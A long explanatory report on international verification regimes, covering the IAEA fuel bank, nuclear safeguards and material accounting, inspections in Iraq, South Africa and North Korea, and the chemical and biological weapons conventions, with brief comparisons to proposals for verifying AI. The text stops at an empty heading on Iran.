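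In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a fuel bank if governments found another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway provided it. The agency bought 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor, and stores it at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. A country with a clean inspection record can buy from the bank at the market price if its supply has failed for non-commercial reasons.

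Several developing countries suspected that the fuel bank was a scheme to stop them from enriching uranium themselves. The agency's Board approved it in 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions, only after making clear that customers would keep that right. As a result, a country can rely on the bank as insurance and still build its own enrichment plant. No country is known to have drawn on the bank, which may show that its existence reassures people or just that the ordinary market works.

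### When governments pool a technology

| Undertaking | What governments would put in | What they would give up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Mines, plants and know-how | The American lead, and the Soviet chance of catching up | Never created |
| Eisenhower's uranium store | Part of their stocks | A say over who got their fuel | Hardly used |
| CERN | Yearly contributions | Very little | Running since 1954 |
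| Smallpox eradication | Vaccine, staff and money | Nothing | Succeeded |
| Fuel bank | $150 million, a third of it private | Nothing | Stocked, not used |

Governments have pooled technology most readily when doing so added to their capabilities without taking any away. CERN's members could keep their own laboratories, and the fuel bank's customers could keep their enrichment plants. Only the Baruch Plan's Authority would have worked by taking capabilities away from governments, which is also why it might have prevented an arms race when a voluntary uranium store could not have.

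Countries' starting positions also affect whether they will share technology. The founders of CERN were all behind and roughly level with one another, so each had more to gain from a shared machine than from its own small one. In 1946 the United States was far ahead and did not need partners, while the Soviet Union was behind but sure it could catch up. Stopping the race at any point would have hurt one of them, and pooling the technology would probably have been easier before either had begun.

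Countries can share technology that has military value, but it is harder. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium together, although the same machines can make bomb material. All three were American allies, the Dutch and the Germans had signed the NPT, and none could compete alone with the huge American plants. Their company, Urenco, is still one of the world's main suppliers of enriched uranium. Sharing also carries a risk of theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

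## How nuclear inspection works

The consultants who rejected inspection in 1946 cited an estimate that a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors. The IAEA now checks nuclear plants around the world with a core group of just over 275. It can do this because each government keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and inspectors test the accounts instead of following the staff. The agency uses the term "safeguards" for the whole system of declarations, accounting, cameras, sampling and visits.

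Safeguards are fairly easy to apply at an ordinary power station, which receives its fuel as sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. They are hardest to apply at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. A reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and extracts the plutonium that formed in the reactor. Japan, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons, has spent more than thirty years building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho that would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year.

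### How much, and how soon

The agency measures its task in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. For each material, the agency also sets a time within which it aims to detect that a significant quantity is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
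| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The agency bases its time goals on how long it estimates a government would need to turn each material into bomb parts. At the reprocessing plant, inspectors therefore need to make monthly checks of the plutonium the plant produces, but only quarterly checks of the used fuel awaiting processing. In July 2025, when Iran was keeping inspectors away from its bombed plants, the agency reminded it that a check of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue by this standard (IAEA, 2026).

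The quantities allow for losses in manufacture, but some critics still think they are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Lower figures would mean more inspections at every plant, and the agency has kept its current figures.

### The declaration and the drawings

Almost every NPT member without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a standard text from the early 1970s. The government must declare all its nuclear material, run a national accounting system and send the agency the design of each plant. At first it could send the design as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but since 1992 the agency has asked for it as soon as the government decides to build.

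Inspectors visit during construction and compare the pipes, tanks and walls with the drawings. At a reprocessing plant this is their best chance to do so, because once the plant starts, radiation keeps people out of much of it for good. Inspectors return periodically to look for changes.

The agency and the government then divide the plant into areas and agree where the operator will measure material going in and out of each. The operator also has to send an itemised list of everything in each area. The list gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, and any change since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

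### Balancing the books

About once a year the operator stops the plant, cleans out the equipment and measures everything. The accounts then come down to one line:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 8,000, shipped 7,900 and ended with 560. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities. This shortfall means very little because it is well within the normal error. Nobody can measure plutonium in hot acid exactly, and some of it sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. An uncertainty of 1 per cent, which is good for this kind of plant, comes to 80 kilograms on 8 tonnes, or ten significant quantities.

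The loss that the agency can reliably detect is larger than the measurement error. If 80 kilograms is the standard deviation of the result, and the agency accepts a false alarm in one year out of 20, it can raise the alarm only when the measured shortfall reaches about 130 kilograms (1.64 × 80). The true loss would have to be about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. Closing the accounts every month helps, because only about 670 kilograms passes through between counts and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kilograms. But an instrument that reads slightly low in January will probably read slightly low in February too, and these errors add up over the year.

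Real plants have had discrepancies of this size without anyone stealing anything. In January 2003 Japan announced that its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years, about 3 per cent of what it had handled. Three months later officials cut the figure to 59 kilograms after working out how much had gone into waste or decayed. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, onto the floor of a sealed cell for around eight months before the operator found it in April 2005. None of the plutonium left the building.

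### Seals, cameras and visits

Because the accounts aren't conclusive at such a plant, the agency also tries to make sure that nothing leaves by an unexpected route. Cameras film the storage areas, and radiation detectors at doorways register any plutonium that passes. At Rokkasho, instruments also track the liquid level in the main tanks, and the agency shares an on-site laboratory with the Japanese authorities so that it doesn't have to fly every sample to Austria. The agency plans to have inspectors present whenever the plant is running.

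After inspectors measure a can of plutonium, they seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't need to measure the can again. The seal doesn't prevent anyone from opening the can, but it shows whether someone has. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told reporters that the first goal of any return to Iran would be to check whether the seals there were intact (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

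Inspectors also save time by sampling. Suppose a store holds 200 identical cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, and someone has emptied four of them to get a significant quantity. If inspectors measure 87 cans at random, they have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. This gives the government good reason not to divert material, even though inspectors leave more than half the cans unmeasured.

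### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The inspections described so far concern plants that a government has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and by the 1980s inspectors were visiting its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel there and correctly concluded that all of it was present.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Tips from member governments and an Iraqi defector helped them decide where to look. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks leaving a site near Fallujah. The trucks carried parts of machines that use giant magnets to enrich uranium, a method the Americans had used during the Second World War and dropped as too expensive. Within weeks Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme.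 In September the inspectors found documents on bomb design. When they refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days.

Thousands of people had worked on Iraq's programme, some of them at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited. The country's agreement with the agency covered all its nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors on routine visits went only to agreed points at declared sites. The agency could in principle demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for a hidden plant. It had no intelligence of its own, so it would have had little idea which sites to ask for.

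The routine checks did have some value. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb before anyone noticed, but the war interrupted the work. When inspectors returned, they could account for that uranium because they had years of records of it. But the agency had been checking only whether a government's accounts were correct, and Iraq's case showed that correct accounts can still be incomplete.

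### The Additional Protocol

The agency first used the powers it already had. In 1992 its Board confirmed that the agency could order special inspections at undeclared places, though North Korea refused the first important request a year later. In the mid-1990s inspectors also began to take environmental samples. They wipe a cotton cloth over a bench, a wall or a ventilation duct, and laboratories search the cloth for particles too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows whether the uranium has been enriched and how far. Removing every particle from a building is very hard.

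Environmental samples show what was once in a building, which accounts can't do. They helped uncover undeclared nuclear material at three places in Iran, which the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) links to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. But a particle doesn't show how it got there, and second-hand equipment can carry particles from its previous owner's factory.

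Other changes needed the consent of governments. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The government must then describe parts of its nuclear industry that involve little or no nuclear material, such as uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and certain research. It must also report its exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. At the reprocessing plant, they could ask to see the workshop next door, which they had no right to do under the older agreement.

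Inspectors still can't go anywhere at any time. They may not visit sites just to work through a list, and the government can hide commercial secrets or keep inspectors out of dangerous rooms, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. If inspectors want to take samples at an undeclared site and the government can't let them in, it has to try to meet their needs at a nearby location.

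The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 144 states with a protocol in force and 47 with only a safeguards agreement. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to adopt the protocol, arguing that they already accept inspections that the nuclear powers escape and should not take on more until those powers disarm. As a result, the agency knows less about both countries than it would under the protocol.

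### South Africa's six bombs

Inspectors faced the reverse problem in South Africa, which had secretly built nuclear weapons and then wanted the world to believe they were gone. It had six complete bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Engineers took the weapons apart and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the agency that autumn, without mentioning the bombs. De Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993.

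Inspectors had missed the dismantling of South Africa's bombs, and the country had destroyed the designs. The inspectors had to establish how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever produced and whether it was all still there. They compared the enrichment plant's daily operating records, going back to the 1970s, with the declared stock. An apparent gap in the balance of uranium-235 took a long time to explain, partly because nobody had measured the plant's waste very carefully at the time. Inspectors also examined the workshops and watched South Africa disable two deep test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

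In September 1993 the agency reported no sign that the declaration was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme had survived. The agency took nearly two decades to reach the same conclusion about all nuclear activity in the country. The uranium from the bombs remains in the country under safeguards.

The government let inspectors go well beyond what its agreement required and offered them both records and people to interview. This cooperation probably mattered more than any inspection technique. Iraq never cooperated as fully, and inspectors were still unable to reach a final conclusion there in 2003. They told the Security Council that March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Iraq had not revived its programme, but the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

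### The evaluation in Vienna

At headquarters, the agency compares inspectors' findings with each government's declarations and any other information it can get. Krawec describes a database that collects news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day. Software ranks each item by likely relevance, and an analyst responsible for the country keeps or discards it. The agency also buys satellite images, and governments pass on information about one another.

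For each state, a team of specialists works out the routes by which the state could get enough material for a bomb. Some routes start with taking material from a declared plant, others with building a hidden one. The team estimates how long each route would take, using a model of a hidden plant that experts from member states helped define. The agency groups the routes by whether they take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and spends more effort on the shorter ones. A country with a large reprocessing plant has a very short route, so it can expect many visits, while a country with one small research reactor may see inspectors rarely. By mid-2025 the agency had used this revised method for 45 states, and nearly all of them got the same number of visits as before or fewer.

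The IAEA publishes its conclusions every year in its Safeguards Statement. The strongest is the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Only countries with an Additional Protocol can receive it. The 2024 breakdown comes from the IAEA and JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

| States | Number, 2024 | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
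| Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Outdated agreement for states with little material | 15 | Nothing |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Material and plants under inspection remained in peaceful use |
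| The five recognised nuclear powers | 5 | Inspected material remained in peaceful use, or was withdrawn as the agreements allow |

The 15 states for which the agency drew no conclusion are mostly small countries with an early form of exemption. This exemption suspends their duty to submit an initial declaration of nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect them, so the agency has decided that it can't vouch for them.

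The group of states with the broader conclusion changed little in the latest Statement, for 2025. The EU (2026) told the Board in June that 75 states had it and 63 were waiting. Ukraine again did not receive the broader conclusion because inspectors couldn't reach some of its declared material during the war. The agency reached no conclusion on material at several Iranian plants.

No state is known to have run a weapons programme while it held the broader conclusion. This is reassuring but weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government hiding a weapons programme has a strong reason not to join the Additional Protocol.

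### Why the five nuclear powers are largely exempt

Inspections under the NPT check whether states are keeping a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, a promise the five recognised nuclear powers never made. If inspectors found a kilogram of plutonium missing from an American power station, they would learn nothing about whether the United States was making bombs, because it may legally make them and has other plants for that purpose.

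In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that this arrangement would put their companies at a commercial disadvantage, because they would have to pay for inspections and show foreigners around their plants while American and British competitors would not. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the agency, and the other four nuclear powers eventually made similar offers. Each government lists the eligible plants and can leave out anything military. The agency then chooses only a few, because inspecting them uses money it could spend where a diversion would matter. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to JAEA. The offers were meant to make treatment fairer, but inspecting ten facilities does little to achieve that.

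### Staff, money and the limits of inspection

By mid-2025 the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states and applied them in all but North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. The agency has about 2,500 employees. An older fact sheet on the American Nuclear Society's website lists 918 safeguards staff, including contractors, who were then responsible for 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material, most of it in used fuel.

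*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to verification. Members rejected even an adjustment for inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards is at a record high. Some also pay late, and in May 2026 the EU complained that €124.2 million of the previous year's contributions, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid.

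Inspectors seem to be adjusting by doing more from a distance. In 2023 the agency carried out 3,136 inspections and other visits and bought 1,768 satellite images, according to IAEA figures. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 visits, bought more than 2,800 images, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

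More money wouldn't remove every limit on inspection. Safeguards track nuclear material, and a team may design a bomb on computers, or test its conventional explosives, without using any. The agency can ask about such work, but its legal right to investigate is much weaker. The NPT also doesn't forbid governments from taking material out of safeguards to fuel submarines. No state without nuclear weapons has yet done this, but Australia, which is buying nuclear-powered submarines, has been negotiating with the agency over how to verify that none of the fuel goes into weapons.

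Inspectors also cannot object to a large stock of bomb material if its owner has declared it. Japan has held more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home in recent years, over 1,000 times the "significant quantity" that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. It still has the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. Any member may leave the NPT at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and inspectors would know almost exactly how much plutonium it had when it left.

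## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors and one without

Inspectors can track the world's plutonium because it is rare and only large plants can produce it. But ordinary industry uses many of the chemicals and nearly all of the equipment that a chemical or biological weapons programme would need. Governments have nevertheless banned both kinds of weapon, through treaties that apply equally to every member, without the exemptions that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects for compliance with the chemical ban, but the biological ban has no inspectors.

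| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | April 1997 | March 1975 |
| Members | 193 | 189 |
| Permanent staff | About 500 | Four |
| Industry inspections | 4,891 by August 2025 | None |

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. In the late 1960s Britain proposed banning biological weapons first. Most armies doubted that these weapons were useful, and President Nixon ended the American biological programme in 1969, so a ban looked possible without inspection. Armies valued their chemical weapons, and the ban on those took another twenty years, largely because no government would destroy its stocks unless it could check that its rivals were doing the same.

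### How the chemical ban works

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. Eight countries declared stocks, and inspectors watched them destroy all 72,304 tonnes, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Russia and the United States, which had owned more than nine-tenths of the total, both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). Fourteen countries also declared 97 chemical weapons factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

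These totals cover only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW (2026) has consistently reported that Syria's first declaration was inaccurate and incomplete.

Preventing new chemical weapons means monitoring civilian industry. To make this manageable, the Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies don't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers bulk industrial products such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Every year each government must declare the sites that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, along with other plants that might be capable of making them.

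The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on the lists. Members can also add to the lists. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed, after someone used one in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England, the year before. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

The agency chooses which declared sites to inspect and gives about two days' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five for a Schedule 3 plant. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. To protect trade secrets, they can set their instruments to identify only listed chemicals. The 4,891 inspections average about 170 a year across several thousand sites, so inspectors rarely visit a typical plant.

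The Convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government can't refuse. The request fails only if three-quarters of the agency's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it. The government may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive in the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the disputed area while they watch the exits.

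No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did would be publicly accusing another member, probably on the basis of intelligence it would rather not reveal, and if the team found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. The accuser might also face a challenge in return. After Salisbury, Britain invited the agency to test samples on British soil instead of demanding entry to a Russian laboratory. Supporters argue that the threat of a challenge still deters cheating, but that threat must weaken each time a government has strong suspicions and doesn't act on them.

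One of the treaty's rules has encouraged countries to join, and another has helped to police individuals. The first bars members from trading Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade. American chemical companies, which stood to lose exports, lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 five days before it took effect. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The second rule requires members to make the banned activities crimes under their own law, but only 131 of the 193 members report having done this fully, according to the OPCW.

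### What the biological ban leaves out

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a culture is legal therefore depends mostly on what its owner intends to do with it. The convention has no schedules of controlled agents and no agency to inspect members. A member that suspects another of a violation may complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, when it accused Ukraine and the United States of running military biological laboratories. China was the only other country to vote for an investigation.

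The four staff form an Implementation Support Unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. They help members hold meetings and file reports, but have no mandate to check anything.

The reports, known as confidence-building measures, began in 1987. Members are supposed to submit one by 15 April each year, covering matters such as their research centres and biological defence work (UNODA, *Confidence Building Measures*). *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), a briefing by the unit's chief, calls them the Convention's only formal tool for promoting transparency. In 2024, 113 members submitted one, a record at the time but only three-fifths of the total. Each government decides whether to make its report public. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, says the reports are widely thought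 too thin to judge compliance by.

### The Soviet breach

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme at about the time the Convention opened for signature. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. By most estimates, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

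In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so in 1980, but had no way to inspect the site. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

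Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Under a private arrangement between the governments, American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that looked far too large for its stated purpose, though their hosts offered explanations for everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits gradually stopped within a few years, partly because Russia kept its military laboratories closed. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* treats it as known that Russia and North Korea run offensive programmes today. Both countries deny it, and no international body has the right to check.

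### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

The Soviet case persuaded many governments that the Convention needed inspectors. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add them, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 210 pages. The protocol would have created an agency like the OPCW. Governments would have declared their most relevant sites, the agency would have visited some of them at random, and members could have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

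On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that further redrafting wouldn't make it acceptable. He argued that the protocol would do little to detect or deter cheating, because a country could hide a weapons programme at a small undeclared site. He also argued that visits would expose American defences against biological attack and the secrets of drug companies. American officials also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls on sensitive equipment.

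European governments, including Britain's, would have accepted the draft. Its supporters expected it to make cheating harder and more expensive, because a government running a secret programme would have to keep its declarations consistent year after year and risk a visit from inspectors. They had never promised that it would catch every violation. They also pointed out that the draft let inspected countries protect their secrets, much as the chemical weapons treaty did, and that American negotiators had pushed to limit declarations and visits before complaining that the result was weak.

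In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The experiment supported Mahley's claim that small sites are hard to find. It also gave critics reason to think that the United States was protecting projects it would not have wanted to declare.

The United States was one of several obstacles. Russia wanted changes that others thought would narrow the ban, while China and Iran objected to the export controls. But the group worked by consensus and couldn't continue without the United States. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

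### Why chemical plants got inspectors

The most important technical difference between chemical and biological weapons is probably the quantity a state has to keep. Armies stored chemical weapons in thousands of tonnes, which took factories, depots and special trains. Living organisms multiply, so a government could keep a small sample and grow a stock when it wanted one. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would therefore learn almost nothing from the IAEA's method of comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it, and there can be no useful equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity".

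Civilian use of the same equipment is a weaker explanation for why only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors, because it applies to both kinds of weapon. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restrictions on breweries. Chemical plants are versatile too, but the OPCW can narrow its search to sites that handle particular substances in bulk. A list of every site with equipment for growing microbes would include universities, hospitals and cheese makers.

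Commercial secrecy mattered, though perhaps less than the drug industry claimed. A company's most valuable property may be a microbe, which an inspector could carry off in a sample. Several governments held trial visits in the 1990s and concluded that hosts could protect such secrets. Chemical manufacturers had similar fears, yet they helped design the inspections they would face. Unlike the drug companies, they faced a trade ban if their country stayed out of the chemical treaty.

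Timing helped the chemical treaty a great deal. The Soviet Union accepted inspection on its own territory only in 1987, too late for the biological treaty of 1972. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, when Moscow and Washington were on good terms and both had ageing stocks to get rid of. The biological protocol reached its final stage just as a new American administration was rejecting the Kyoto Protocol. If negotiators had begun work on the protocol in 1988, the biological ban might well have inspectors today, although their findings would be less conclusive than the OPCW's.

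Two cases suggest how much inspectors could have found under the biological weapons ban. UN inspectors in Iraq, who could go almost anywhere, uncovered a biological programme after 1991, partly by noticing that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Even so, Iraq did not admit to the programme until 1995. The Salisbury poisoning suggests that inspectors could also have missed a lot, because it came less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. OPCW inspectors are good at finding arsenals, but a bottle of nerve agent is about as hard for them to find as a culture in a freezer.

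### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to discuss verification for the first time since 2001, in a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. The most prominent offer came from the United States, which had ended the earlier talks. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

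The White House published no plan. Jean Pascal Zanders, an arms-control researcher, traced what became of the proposal in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026). American officials submitted no paper to the working group that December. Instead they held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI could "possibly support" eventual verification measures but did not explain how, and he did not mention AI in his closing call for new thinking on verification. The annual meeting of members was due to last three days but met for only one, because members could not agree on its programme of work.

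Software could help by comparing a country's report with scientific papers, company records and other public information in many languages, and pointing out omissions without a site visit, as Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests. But about two-fifths of members send no report, and a secret laboratory doesn't publish papers. Biopreparat would have looked like a drug company in the public record too. Somebody would still have to go and ask questions, and governments would have to trust whoever ran the software.

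By the working group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. The report would set up one body to advise on science and another to organise help for poorer members. It would also create another working group to consider verification measures, which might include binding ones. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions and American questions about the words "legally-binding". Countries also disagreed over trade sanctions and over how far the new bodies should rely on consensus. The agreement is provisional until every member accepts the whole report.

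The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Even with a deal, members would only be starting talks about inspection, as they were in 1995.

### When a technology is small, cheap and civilian

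To monitor such a technology, inspectors need some step that is hard to hide. For the chemical treaty, that step is the bulk purchase of listed substances. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the treaty as one of its models for restricting the chips used to train AI. The comparison is reasonable as long as training takes large numbers of specialised chips from a few makers, but it works poorly for a finished model, which can be copied like any other file.

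Without such a step, governments can still monitor suppliers. Many companies that make synthetic DNA already screen their orders, mostly voluntarily. Since the 1980s, the UN secretary-general has also been able to send experts to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks, even in countries that have joined neither treaty. These investigations don't require a list of sites, but they begin only after people may already have been hurt.

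Few governments have built biological weapons in the past fifty years, and Guthrie gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. Lewis gives another reason, that the weapons are unpredictable and may infect the side that uses them. Both are probably right, but a treaty banning a technology that armies and companies are eager to use would lack that second deterrent.

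## What happens when a state breaks the rules

A government that suspects another of making biological weapons can do little except complain to the Security Council. Nuclear cases end up there too, but only after several steps, any of which can stall. Inspectors give their findings to the IAEA's director general, who reports to the Board of Governors. The Board votes on whether the facts amount to "non-compliance". If they do, Article XII.C of the agency's Statute requires it to report the state to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can also withdraw its technical help, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's rights as a member. Harsher measures are up to the Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

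The Board has some freedom in deciding what counts as non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance, partly because it had admitted the work. The Board has found only six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Two of these cases were hardly disputed, since Romania itself reported the work done under its former dictator and Libya had already agreed to disarm.

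### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off inspection until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio between them gives a rough date for when the plutonium was separated. Samples from the laboratory pointed to several batches from different years. American satellite photographs also showed two nearby sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work.

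An IAEA fact sheet gives the sequence that followed. In February 1993 the director general asked for a special inspection of the two places, and North Korea refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council only called on North Korea to comply, and China still abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

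The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of a separate, secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and on 10 January 2003 said that it could "no longer remain bound to the NPT". It claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. International Peace Institute (2010) observed that the case cast doubt on whether the treaty's withdrawal rules were adequate. The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea legally left.

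The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea only after the country tested a bomb in October 2006. By the end of 2017, after five more tests, the Council had banned exports of coal, iron and textiles and capped oil imports. China and Russia voted for all these sanctions. North Korea's official exports fell by more than four-fifths in 2018, but the government kept its weapons. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations. Outside estimates put the arsenal at about 50 warheads in early 2025.

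Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, when only a small amount of plutonium was involved. But China feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb, and Seoul lies within range of the North's artillery, so neither sanctions nor a military strike looked attractive while there was still time to stop the programme. The IAEA now monitors the country mostly by satellite. Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports its latest finding, an extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Builders started it in mid-September and finished the outside by late October.

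### Iran, from 2002 to the 2015 deal

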